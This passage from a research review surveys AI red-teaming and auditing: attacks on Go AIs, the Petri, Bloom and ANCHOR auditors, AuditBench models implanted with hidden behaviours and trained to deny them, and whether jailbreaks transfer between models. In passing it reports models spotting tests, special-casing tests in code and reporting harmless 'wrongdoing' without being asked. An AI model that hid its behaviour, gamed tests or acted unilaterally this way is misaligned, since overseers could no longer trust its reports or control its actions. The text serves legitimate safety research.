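Replaying a failure in other simulators can also show whether it is real. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a driving failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of the simulators used. The driving system stays the same and only the simulator changes, so a failure that doesn't transfer is a reason to doubt the test, because the simulator may be at fault.

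### Attacks on Go programs

In the board game Go, failure is clearly defined because the rules decide who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also query KataGo's network, which helped it predict KataGo's replies.

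KataGo's strength depends on its visits, the amount of searching it does before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of games against it. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or so before the capture.

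Wang and colleagues then tried the attacker, unchanged, on two other programs that play better than any human. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A player who loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against such programs, so nearly all of this success is lift, even though retention looks very low. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it planned its moves as if it were still playing KataGo.

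People adapted the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness clearly wasn't unique to KataGo. Without win rates for these other programs, it is hard to say how much better people did than the original attacker.

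KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network that KataGo and similar programs use. The table shows how often attackers won.

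| Defence | Original attacker | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | Never | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The two figures in each of the first two rows come from different attackers. All the new attackers started from some version of the original one. Most found variations on the ring attack, but the attacker that won 91% of games found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

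The transformer searched far more deeply against the new attacker than against the original one, which should have made it harder to beat. If it had searched equally deeply against both, the original attacker's retention would therefore probably be below 3%. A tester who tried only the original attacker might have concluded that all three defences worked.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the new attackers against the first two defences needed between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the programs they beat.

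During the nine rounds, each new attacker could usually beat earlier versions of KataGo but usually lost to later ones. Jailbreaks also transferred better in one direction, from strict models to lax ones. Old attackers are therefore unlikely to work well against a new release until they have trained against it.

### What helped transfer

Further training on the target worked best when the old attacker had not become too specialised. Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker that found the two-stone trick from an early version of the original attacker, to encourage it to explore. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer sometimes had to discard the old weights because the attacker explored too little, and NVIDIA's attacker did better on some new goals partway through its training than at the end. Testers would therefore do well to save early copies of an attacker, even if the final one scores higher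 on the model it trained against.

The reward also has to stay correct when the method moves to a new target. A collision is a failure in every version of a car, so an attacker can learn from its mistakes on the new target without new instructions. When the goal is stated in words, someone has to check that the examples and the detector still match the description. Reading a few dozen replies would probably reveal a mismatch like the one with the image links.

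Even with a correct reward, an old attacker helps only if the old and new failures overlap. If a car's blind spot shrinks, part of the old failure remains, but if the blind spot moves to the other side of the car, there may be no overlap. The tester usually can't know in advance whether the failures overlap. One precaution that takes little extra work is to train an old attacker and a fresh one side by side, and to keep training both for a while even if the old one does better at first.

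## Automated auditors and hidden behaviours

Every attacker in the previous sections had a stated goal, such as a collision, a lost game of Go or a price in dollars, but an automated auditor may first have to work out what is wrong with a model. The auditor of the shopping assistant, for example, was not told to look into tea.

An auditor is hard to test because, if it reports nothing on a new model, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers therefore train models to misbehave in known ways and count how many of these implanted behaviours an auditor finds.

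### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025 Anthropic released an open-source auditor called Petri. A researcher gives Petri seed instructions, which describe a situation or concern in ordinary language, such as whether a model would blackmail someone to preserve its goals. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan, invents a setting and writes everything the target model is shown, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools the target uses. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can rewind it and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and other concerns, and the researcher reads the ones that score worst.

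Anthropic first ran 111 seeds on 14 models. In some scenarios, the target came across evidence of wrongdoing while doing routine work for an invented company. Several models tried to report the company without being asked, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. Bloom works out what the behaviour would look like, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Its main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. A researcher might use Petri to discover that a model flatters people, then use Bloom to estimate how often it does so.

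A test of Bloom compared Claude models instructed to show ten quirks with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

The results also depended on which model ran the conversations, even when the target and the scenarios stayed the same. One quirk was to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, the model with this quirk scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points when other models ran them.

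Many newer target models recognise tests and may behave better during them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seed scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But the new scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets overlooked them, so a lower score on a realistic test can mean that the model missed the opportunity. In Petri's third version, Anthropic added an option to test a model inside the real software it is used with, and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

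### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what objective their colleagues had implanted in it, and three of them found it. But people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so it is a slow way to compare auditing tools.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

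The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models to imitate transcripts of 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. In March 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. To make the models more secretive, the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite the replies without the admissions.

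Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a model to copy these rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced confessions further. Combining two ways of implanting each of the 14 behaviours with these two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

### What the investigator found

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups, it could chat with the target and add to its instructions, and in 12 of them it had an extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. With each set-up, the agent investigated every model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs.

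| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues plain text, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target must continue a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
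| Petri summaries | The agent reads about 50 conversations that Petri has already held | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's representations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolding here means that a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the answers to the agent. This scaffolding accounts for nearly all the benefit of the three best tools.

Honesty steering is one of five white-box tools. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's representations into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". A third, the activation oracle, is a model that describes another model's representations in words. None of the white-box tools did as well overall as the three scaffolded ones.

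Allowing ten guesses makes this test lenient. An agent that always included flattery and self-promotion among its ten would be right about the models with those behaviours without investigating anything. Wrong guesses also carry no penalty, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### From documents to transcripts

The average success rate across all set-ups was 51.3% on models with document training and SFT, but only 22.2% on models with transcript training and KTO. On the harder group, nine of the twelve extra tools made the agent less successful than it was with chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

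The difference is clearest with the best tool, scaffolded text completion. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on the transcript-trained models must have been about 31%.

A likely reason is that the document-trained models learned a written description of their own behaviour. When such a model continues plain text, it may produce a similar document that describes the behaviour. The training against confession used conversations, so it probably did little to change what the model writes outside a chat. That would explain why KTO barely reduced the tool's success on these models. A transcript-trained model may have no such description to reproduce, so the agent has to find a situation that brings out the behaviour and then recognise it.

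The white-box tools showed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with SFT, success stayed at about 34%, and on models with KTO the tools lowered it by three to four points. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that simple ways of reading a model's representations could reveal the content of its training documents.

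Training on transcripts can also leave traces of a hidden behaviour. One model trained this way praised only Anthropic researchers, and chat alone rarely exposed this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

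The tools may have failed on harder models partly because the researchers tuned them on twelve of the 56 models, all trained with SFT and none with KTO. Sparse autoencoders also had their best result on one of those twelve, a document-trained model that argued against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. Three other tools did better on that model, with 14 or 15 successes.

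### Good evidence, poor use of it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested what each tool revealed without an agent. They found a "tool-to-agent gap", where some tools produced accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent find it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the target's reply, it often used words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to think of many good prompts itself.

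Other tools distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them. In half of those runs, it tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which wasn't one of the 14 behaviours. The summaries did help with the four models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. The agent identified that behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But on the four models with strong views on animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

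Petri's low score is therefore partly a result of the seeds it was given. The benchmark used Petri's original default seeds, which mostly concern sabotage and other high-stakes situations. Petri might have scored much better on these behaviours with seeds about everyday conversation.

The agent also failed to reach the right hypothesis in two cases where it had good evidence. When a problem was impossible, one model wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Its sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agent attributed this to flattery. A more capable agent than Haiku might have done better in both cases.

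### Detectors that fail without warning

An auditor can also use a detector, a small model trained on examples to label behaviour. If a developer replaces the model being tested, the detector will keep producing labels even if they are no longer correct.

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) used a text-based dungeon game to test whether classifiers trained on one model's behaviour work on other models. Llama 3.1-8B played characters that each had one of nine moral outlooks, from lawful good to chaotic evil, and one of four motives. Starace and Soule trained two classifiers on the characters' actions and questions, one to infer the outlook and the other to infer the motive. They then applied both classifiers, without retraining, to games in which other models played the same kinds of character.

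| Model playing the characters | Outlook identified (chance is 11.1%) | Motive identified (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (source) | 34.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |

The outlook classifier fell to chance on only one of the three new models, Llama 3.3-70B, although Starace and Soule write that it did so on all three. On Mistral, it kept 45% of its advantage over chance.

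On Llama 3.3-70B, the classifier labelled 99% of games lawful good, so it must have given that label to nearly all the games with evil characters. Nothing in its output marked these labels as unreliable. Starace and Soule caught the failure because they had assigned the characters and so knew the right answers. To a tester without those answers, the model would have seemed to behave well in almost every game.

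The cause may have been the larger model's writing style. Its characters' questions, which the classifier used as evidence, averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the source model. A judge model rated the larger Llama among the best at staying in character, although the judge scored only 12 examples from each model. Accuracy was lower for models whose questions differed more from the source model's, but three models are too few to be sure of the pattern. Starace and Soule did not train classifiers on the new models, so retention is unknown, and some of the new characters may be harder to classify.

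The averages for motive hide a similar failure. The classifier recognised characters who wanted wealth in at least 98% of games on every model, but recognised those who wanted safety in only 6% to 21% of games on the new models. A tester who checked only characters who wanted wealth would have concluded that the classifier transferred almost perfectly. Before relying on a detector for a new model, a tester should have that model act out every behaviour the detector is meant to recognise, and check the labels.

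### Auditors that refuse or give up easily

An auditor may also understate risk because it doesn't try hard enough. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through typed commands on tasks based on crimes in US court records. They trained an auditor to act as a malicious user who persists after a refusal. This auditor has a stated goal, so it is closer to an attacker than to Petri.

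Song and Qi compared it with Petri on Claude Haiku 4.5. They scored each auditor from 0 to 100 with the formula

(1 − r) × (h + c) / 2,

where r is the share of tasks that the target refused, h is how much it helped with the others, and c is how large the resulting harm could be.

| Auditor | Target refused | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | 78.6% | 13.0 |
| Petri with ANCHOR's tasks | 96.6% | 1.5 |
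| The same, with role-play instructions | 85.7% | 5.7 |
| The same, with a stronger auditor model | 82.6% | 12.9 |
| ANCHOR | 0% | 82.1 |

Dividing Petri's score by the share of tasks the target accepted gives about 61, compared with 82 for ANCHOR. Most of the gap therefore comes from refusals that ANCHOR's auditor overcame and Petri's didn't. A developer who had used only Petri would have thought the model much safer against a determined criminal than it was.

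The comparison isn't quite fair to Petri, because its creators designed it for broad exploration. Petri also simulated the target's surroundings, while ANCHOR ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may itself have affected how often the model refused. ANCHOR's auditor was also persistent, averaging about 20 turns per task. Song and Qi suggest that Bloom has the same weakness as Petri, but they didn't test this.

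Some auditor models, like some untrained attackers, won't attempt the task. Without its special training, the model underlying Song and Qi's auditor refused to plan any of ten test cases. Audits should therefore count the auditor's refusals separately from the target's.

### Are implanted behaviours realistic?

Success on AuditBench matters only if implanted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their implanted behaviours may be easier to find, because a short round of training on one behaviour changes only a small part of a model's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that exploits this by subtracting a model's original weights from its new ones and keeping only the strongest direction of change, which tends to isolate the implanted behaviour. A fault that developed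 gradually, alongside everything else the model learned, might not be concentrated in one direction.

Each AuditBench model also has a main fault that can be described in one sentence, so a short guess can match it. A fault that arises naturally could be a loose collection of habits that two careful auditors would describe differently.

In another respect, the implanted behaviours may be too hard to find, because the researchers trained their models to deny them. Many accidental faults are in plain view. For example, the models that reported harmless wrongdoing to outsiders did so openly. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more, so AuditBench could overstate or understate how well auditors would do on accidental faults.

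The main reply is that researchers can't count what an auditor misses unless they know which hidden behaviours a model has, and implanting those behaviours is the most direct way to know. Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training best resembles that of future models. This is sensible, but no tool in their study clearly helped with all four kinds of training they tested.

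Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody implanted. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier Anthropic agent that found seven of ten implanted behaviours. The agent also found what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4, in which conversations drift towards mystical themes.

Some models in the first version of AuditBench had an accidental fault that made them write the user's next message after finishing a reply. The researchers found it when they had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. About a fifth of the transcripts they sampled showed the fault, almost all from models trained with KTO. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the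 affected models and repeated the experiments.

These discoveries show that auditors can find natural faults, but not how many they miss, because nobody has a complete list of any model's faults. The best tool's 58% is therefore useful for comparing tools on these models, but it doesn't estimate the chance of catching a natural fault. Developers could get closer to that estimate by keeping old model versions with accidental faults they have since diagnosed, and testing whether new auditors find those faults.

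## Does transfer show that models share their failures?

Finding a fault in one model is worth more if other models probably have the same fault. Attacks that transfer seem to show that they do. The argument has four steps:

1. The same input makes two models fail.
2. Models with nothing relevant in common would rarely fail on the same input by coincidence.
3. The best explanation is therefore a common cause.
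4. That cause will also make both models fail on inputs nobody has tried yet.

Angell and colleagues defend a version of this argument about jailbreaks, attributing their transfer to "shared representations rather than incidental flaws". If they are right, a tester can learn about many models by studying one.

### Did both models really fail in the same way?

Two models can fail on the same input for different reasons. If a jailbreak puts a mildly improper request in a story, one model may answer because of the story, while the other would have answered the plain request.

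The judge can also make a failure look shared when it isn't. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people agreed with an automatic judge about only 22% of the replies it had flagged as harmful. Angell and colleagues used another version of that judge with the same threshold. The 22% doesn't apply directly to their study, because some attacks in the human-labelled sample made thousands of attempts per request, which produced more false alarms. But if a judge tends to wrongly flag replies to a particular request, it will do so whichever model wrote them, and the request will seem to break every model.

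To separate a shared judge from a shared weakness, people can reread the replies from both models. Adding more automatic judges helps less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The panel was therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

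Judges can also hide shared failures, because a model that grades another's answers from its own knowledge marks a wrong answer as correct if it has the same error in that knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

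### How surprising is the coincidence?

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the target. A tester finds 20 attacks on one model, and seven of them (35%) work on another. Suppose each attack had a 35% chance of working if the models share a weakness. If they don't, it had the same chance as an unrelated attack, b. The evidence then favours a shared weakness by a factor of

(0.35 / b)⁷ × (0.65 / (1 − b))¹³.

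| Success rate of unrelated attacks | Factor in favour of a shared weakness | Probability of a shared weakness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 5,900 | 99.98% |
| 30% | 1.1 | 53% |

A 35% transfer rate is overwhelming evidence of shared failures if the target is strong, but almost no evidence if the target is so weak that unrelated attacks succeed 30% of the time. Against the weak target, 70 successes in 200 attacks would favor shared failures by a factor of only about 3. Thousands of attacks would establish that the transfer rate really is higher than 30%, but the tester's attacks could simply be a little stronger than the unrelated ones.

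The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the seven successful attacks were minor rewordings of one prompt, together they would provide little more evidence than a single success. Even against the strong target, a single success favours a shared weakness by only 7 to 1.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two influences. If two models fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and their failures have correlation ρ, the share on which both fail is

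p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Dividing the probability that both models fail by p₁, the first model's failure rate, gives the transfer rate from the first model to the second. Suppose the first model fails on 10% of inputs and 35% of those failures transfer. If the second model fails on 5% of all inputs, the correlation between the two models' failures is 0.46. If it fails on 30%, the correlation is 0.04.

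Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its representations. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for models from different families, but the share was slightly higher. Choosing models from different families did little to prevent joint failures, because much of the overlap came from how often each model was wrong.

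### Other things that could link two models

Shared representations are only one of several explanations for transfer, even if people have checked the replies and attacks transfer far more often than unrelated attacks succeed.

An attack may transfer because the target model is unusually weak against that type of attack. Ball and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ambra Demontis and colleagues, which argued that the transfer of adversarial examples depends on a model's complexity as well as on how similar the two models' gradients are. Complexity is a property of one model, so it can increase transfer even when the two models aren't similar. A weak target should fail about equally often whichever model the attacks came from, whereas if shared representations are responsible, it should fail more often on attacks from models that resemble it.

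Overlapping training data could also explain shared failures, since language models learn from much of the same public text. If a popular website gives the wrong date for a battle, two models may repeat it even if they represent history quite differently. Researchers could test this by removing the error from one model's training data and retraining the model. If it then gets the date right while its representations otherwise stay much the same, the data was the cause. But overlapping data isn't always enough. Image networks trained by different methods on the same photographs shared few fragile features.

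One model may also have learned from another's outputs. The imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that this increases transfer even when the outputs are harmless. Researchers could separate imitation from similarity that arose independently by comparing pairs of models with equally similar representations, where one model learned from the other in only some of the pairs.

Common ancestry, where developers train two models further from the same original weights, is similar to imitation. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the representations of a Llama 2 chatbot can predict, with about 75% accuracy or more, which jailbreaks will work on a new model derived from it. These models do share structure, but that gives little reason to expect the same failures in a model with different ancestors.

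Finally, developers may copy each other's safety training. If two companies use the same public collection of refusals, and it includes no requests written as crossword clues, both models may answer harmful requests in that form. To test this, a researcher could give one base model two different kinds of safety training, and give two dissimilar base models the same kind. If attacks transfer between the models with the same safety training, that training is the more likely cause. Meade and colleagues ran part of this test. They trained a Llama 2 base model to copy the finished chatbot, and attack suffixes that failed on the original worked on the copy.

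Several of these explanations can be true at once, and overlapping data or imitation may work by making models' representations more similar. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If models learned the same wrong date for a battle, their shared errors should be limited to that battle. If they copied the same safety training, they should also fail on other disguises missing from that training. If the failures come from common ancestry, they should appear mainly in related models.

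### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Studying ordinary mistakes avoids some of these problems because nobody has selected the inputs to break a particular model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions, which can also be scored without a judge. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This test is demanding because, like a targeted attack on an image classifier, it counts only a specific wrong answer.

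| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies. On HELM, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13.5 points.

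Two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the Google and Writer models, but the 99.87% agreement suggests a common origin much more than it suggests that the two companies independently arrived at the same mistakes.

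Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a score called CAPA, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, they score 0.28. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.)

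They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher similarity scores, and the trend was steeper among instruction-trained models than among base models. For example, the base versions of a Falcon model and a Llama model scored 0.04 as a pair, and the instruction-trained versions scored 0.17. This suggests that later training makes models more alike, perhaps because developers use similar data. Part of the increase could come from the measure, since models that put more probability on their top answers can score higher even if those answers haven't changed.

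### What should unrelated models have in common?

These results depend on how often unrelated models would make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. If half the questions are easy, each model is right half the time, so a baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of questions. They do so on 82%, because both tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

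Goel and colleagues checked for this by sorting questions by difficulty, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. But their check doesn't account for wrong answers that are especially tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for both question difficulty and tempting wrong answers by estimating a separate difficulty for every answer option. Most of the excess correlation on the two leaderboards then shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

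This doesn't prove that the models are unrelated. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake common to all the models looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost unrelated, but a correlation among them appeared as models from other developers were added. Testers who compare transferred attacks with "unrelated" ones face the same problem. If every available model has the same weakness, the unrelated attacks will exploit it too, and the comparison will show nothing unusual.

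Jo and colleagues also found two clusters of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard that matched the models' contributors, families and development methods better than their skills. They take this as evidence of some real shared structure among the leaderboard's models. That structure seems more likely to come from common origins than from a general convergence of representations.

The way a test is run can also produce shared mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended on a single small Llama model. Without that preference, there was only marginal evidence of other structure.

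Correlated forecasting errors can be even more misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.8. High correlations are therefore expected even among forecasters with no shared flaw.

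The probes used by Gorbett and colleagues come closer to testing representations directly. If models shared only a habit of answering "yes", the probes' errors should have been less correlated than the errors in written answers. The correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers, a difference well within the uncertainty. The correlation for probes also stayed about the same when the two models' probes were trained on different examples. These results lend some support to Angell and colleagues, although claims that are hard for any model would also produce correlated errors.

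### From pairs of models to all of them

Transfer between pairs of models doesn't show how often a whole group will fail together. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and every pair fails together 25% of the time, as chance predicts. All three will fail together 12.5% of the time if they fail independently, but never if the number of models that fail on each input is always even, and 25% of the time if that number is always odd.

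Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often language models all fail on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. Grading errors are also a risk, because an earlier version of Chen's automatic grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

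Even when all models fail a question, they may not fail in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models in a test got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most common wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

### Failures nobody has found yet

Two models can fail for the same reason, but that reason may be too narrow to predict new failures. If both learned the wrong date for a battle, the error will affect their answers to many questions about that battle, but it doesn't help predict whether both are vulnerable to role-play.

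In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether behaviour on one kind of prompt predicts failures on another. They compared 79 models' answers to prompts from one category, then predicted each model's attack success rate in other categories from the five models whose answers were most similar. This worked better than using the average for all models, and usually better than the average for the same provider. Answers to harmless prompts worked about as well as answers to a typical harmful category.

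The result supports the idea that unseen failures are partly predictable, but it concerns how often a model fails, not which inputs make it fail. Two models could each fail on 40% of prompts and share no more failures than expected by chance. Helm and colleagues interpret their measure as capturing a model's general behaviour more than its weakness to a particular category.

To identify individual shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims from among those that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.82 with one type of probe on new claims from the same dataset, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it hadn't seen. Shared errors therefore have something in common across subjects, but much less than within one. The detector did no better with both models' representations than with the better single model's, so it was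 probably recognising signs of error in each model separately.

### When attacks don't transfer

Two models can share a weakness even when an attack that works on one fails on the other. For example, two theatres might run chatbots that must not give away the ending of a thriller. Both chatbots have the same flaw: they tell the ending to anyone they take for a member of the cast. The first learned from backstage group chats and recognises actors by their slang, while the second learned from formal emails and looks for a signature that names a role.

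Replaying messages that worked on one chatbot can miss a failure that it shares with another. For example, a tester who pretends to be an actor might find 20 slangy messages that make the first chatbot fail, none of which work on the second. If the tester keeps the pretence but rewrites the messages as formal emails, the second chatbot fails too. Making both chatbots verify who they are talking to would fix the problem.

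How much the 20 failures matter depends on how sensitive the flaw is to wording. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unrelated messages work 5% of the time and the tester initially thinks a shared flaw is 50% likely. If 35% of the messages would transfer when the flaw is shared, 20 failures reduce the probability of a shared flaw to about 0.05%. If only 10% would transfer, they reduce it to 25%.

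Attacks can also fail to transfer because a developer has trained the target to refuse that exact wording, or because the target can't decode a cipher. Rotating a model's representations is enough to stop an attack on them from transferring, as Gupta and colleagues showed for two networks that behave identically.

A trained attacker gets around differences in wording, but its success on two models doesn't show that they share a flaw, because it can tailor its attacks to each one. The tester has to read the successful attacks and check whether they exploit the same flaw. The tester can also try the same fix on both models. Helm and colleagues took examples of refusals that had protected one model and added them to other models' prompts. The examples worked better on models that behaved similarly, but choosing the most similar model beat choosing one from the same provider by only about two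 percentage points.

### Which transfer is evidence of what

| What works on both models | What it suggests they share | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The same input, causing any failure | Some weakness, of an unknown kind | The target is weak or the judge is wrong |
| The same input, causing the same specific error | Features, training data or an ancestor | Any model would find that error tempting |
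| The same strategy in different words | A flaw in behaviour, such as trusting a claimed identity | The strategy works on each model for a different reason |
| The same change to their internal numbers | Closely aligned representations, often from a common ancestor | The change is large enough to disrupt almost any model |
| The same trained attacker | Possibly nothing | The attacker adapts to each model |
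| The same search method, started afresh | Possibly nothing | The method finds different failures in each model |

A strategy is more useful than an exact input for predicting undiscovered failures, because the tester can use it to write new inputs and see whether both models fail on those too. An exact input that breaks two models may be the only one that does.

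## Is one general auditor worth building?

A general auditor can be useful even if models share none of their failures, as long as its search method works on each model. Developers and governments could pay for one auditor to use on many models, or build a new auditor for each model and rely more on human testers.

### The case for a general auditor

The argument for building one has four premises:

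1. Skill at finding failures in some models carries over to others.
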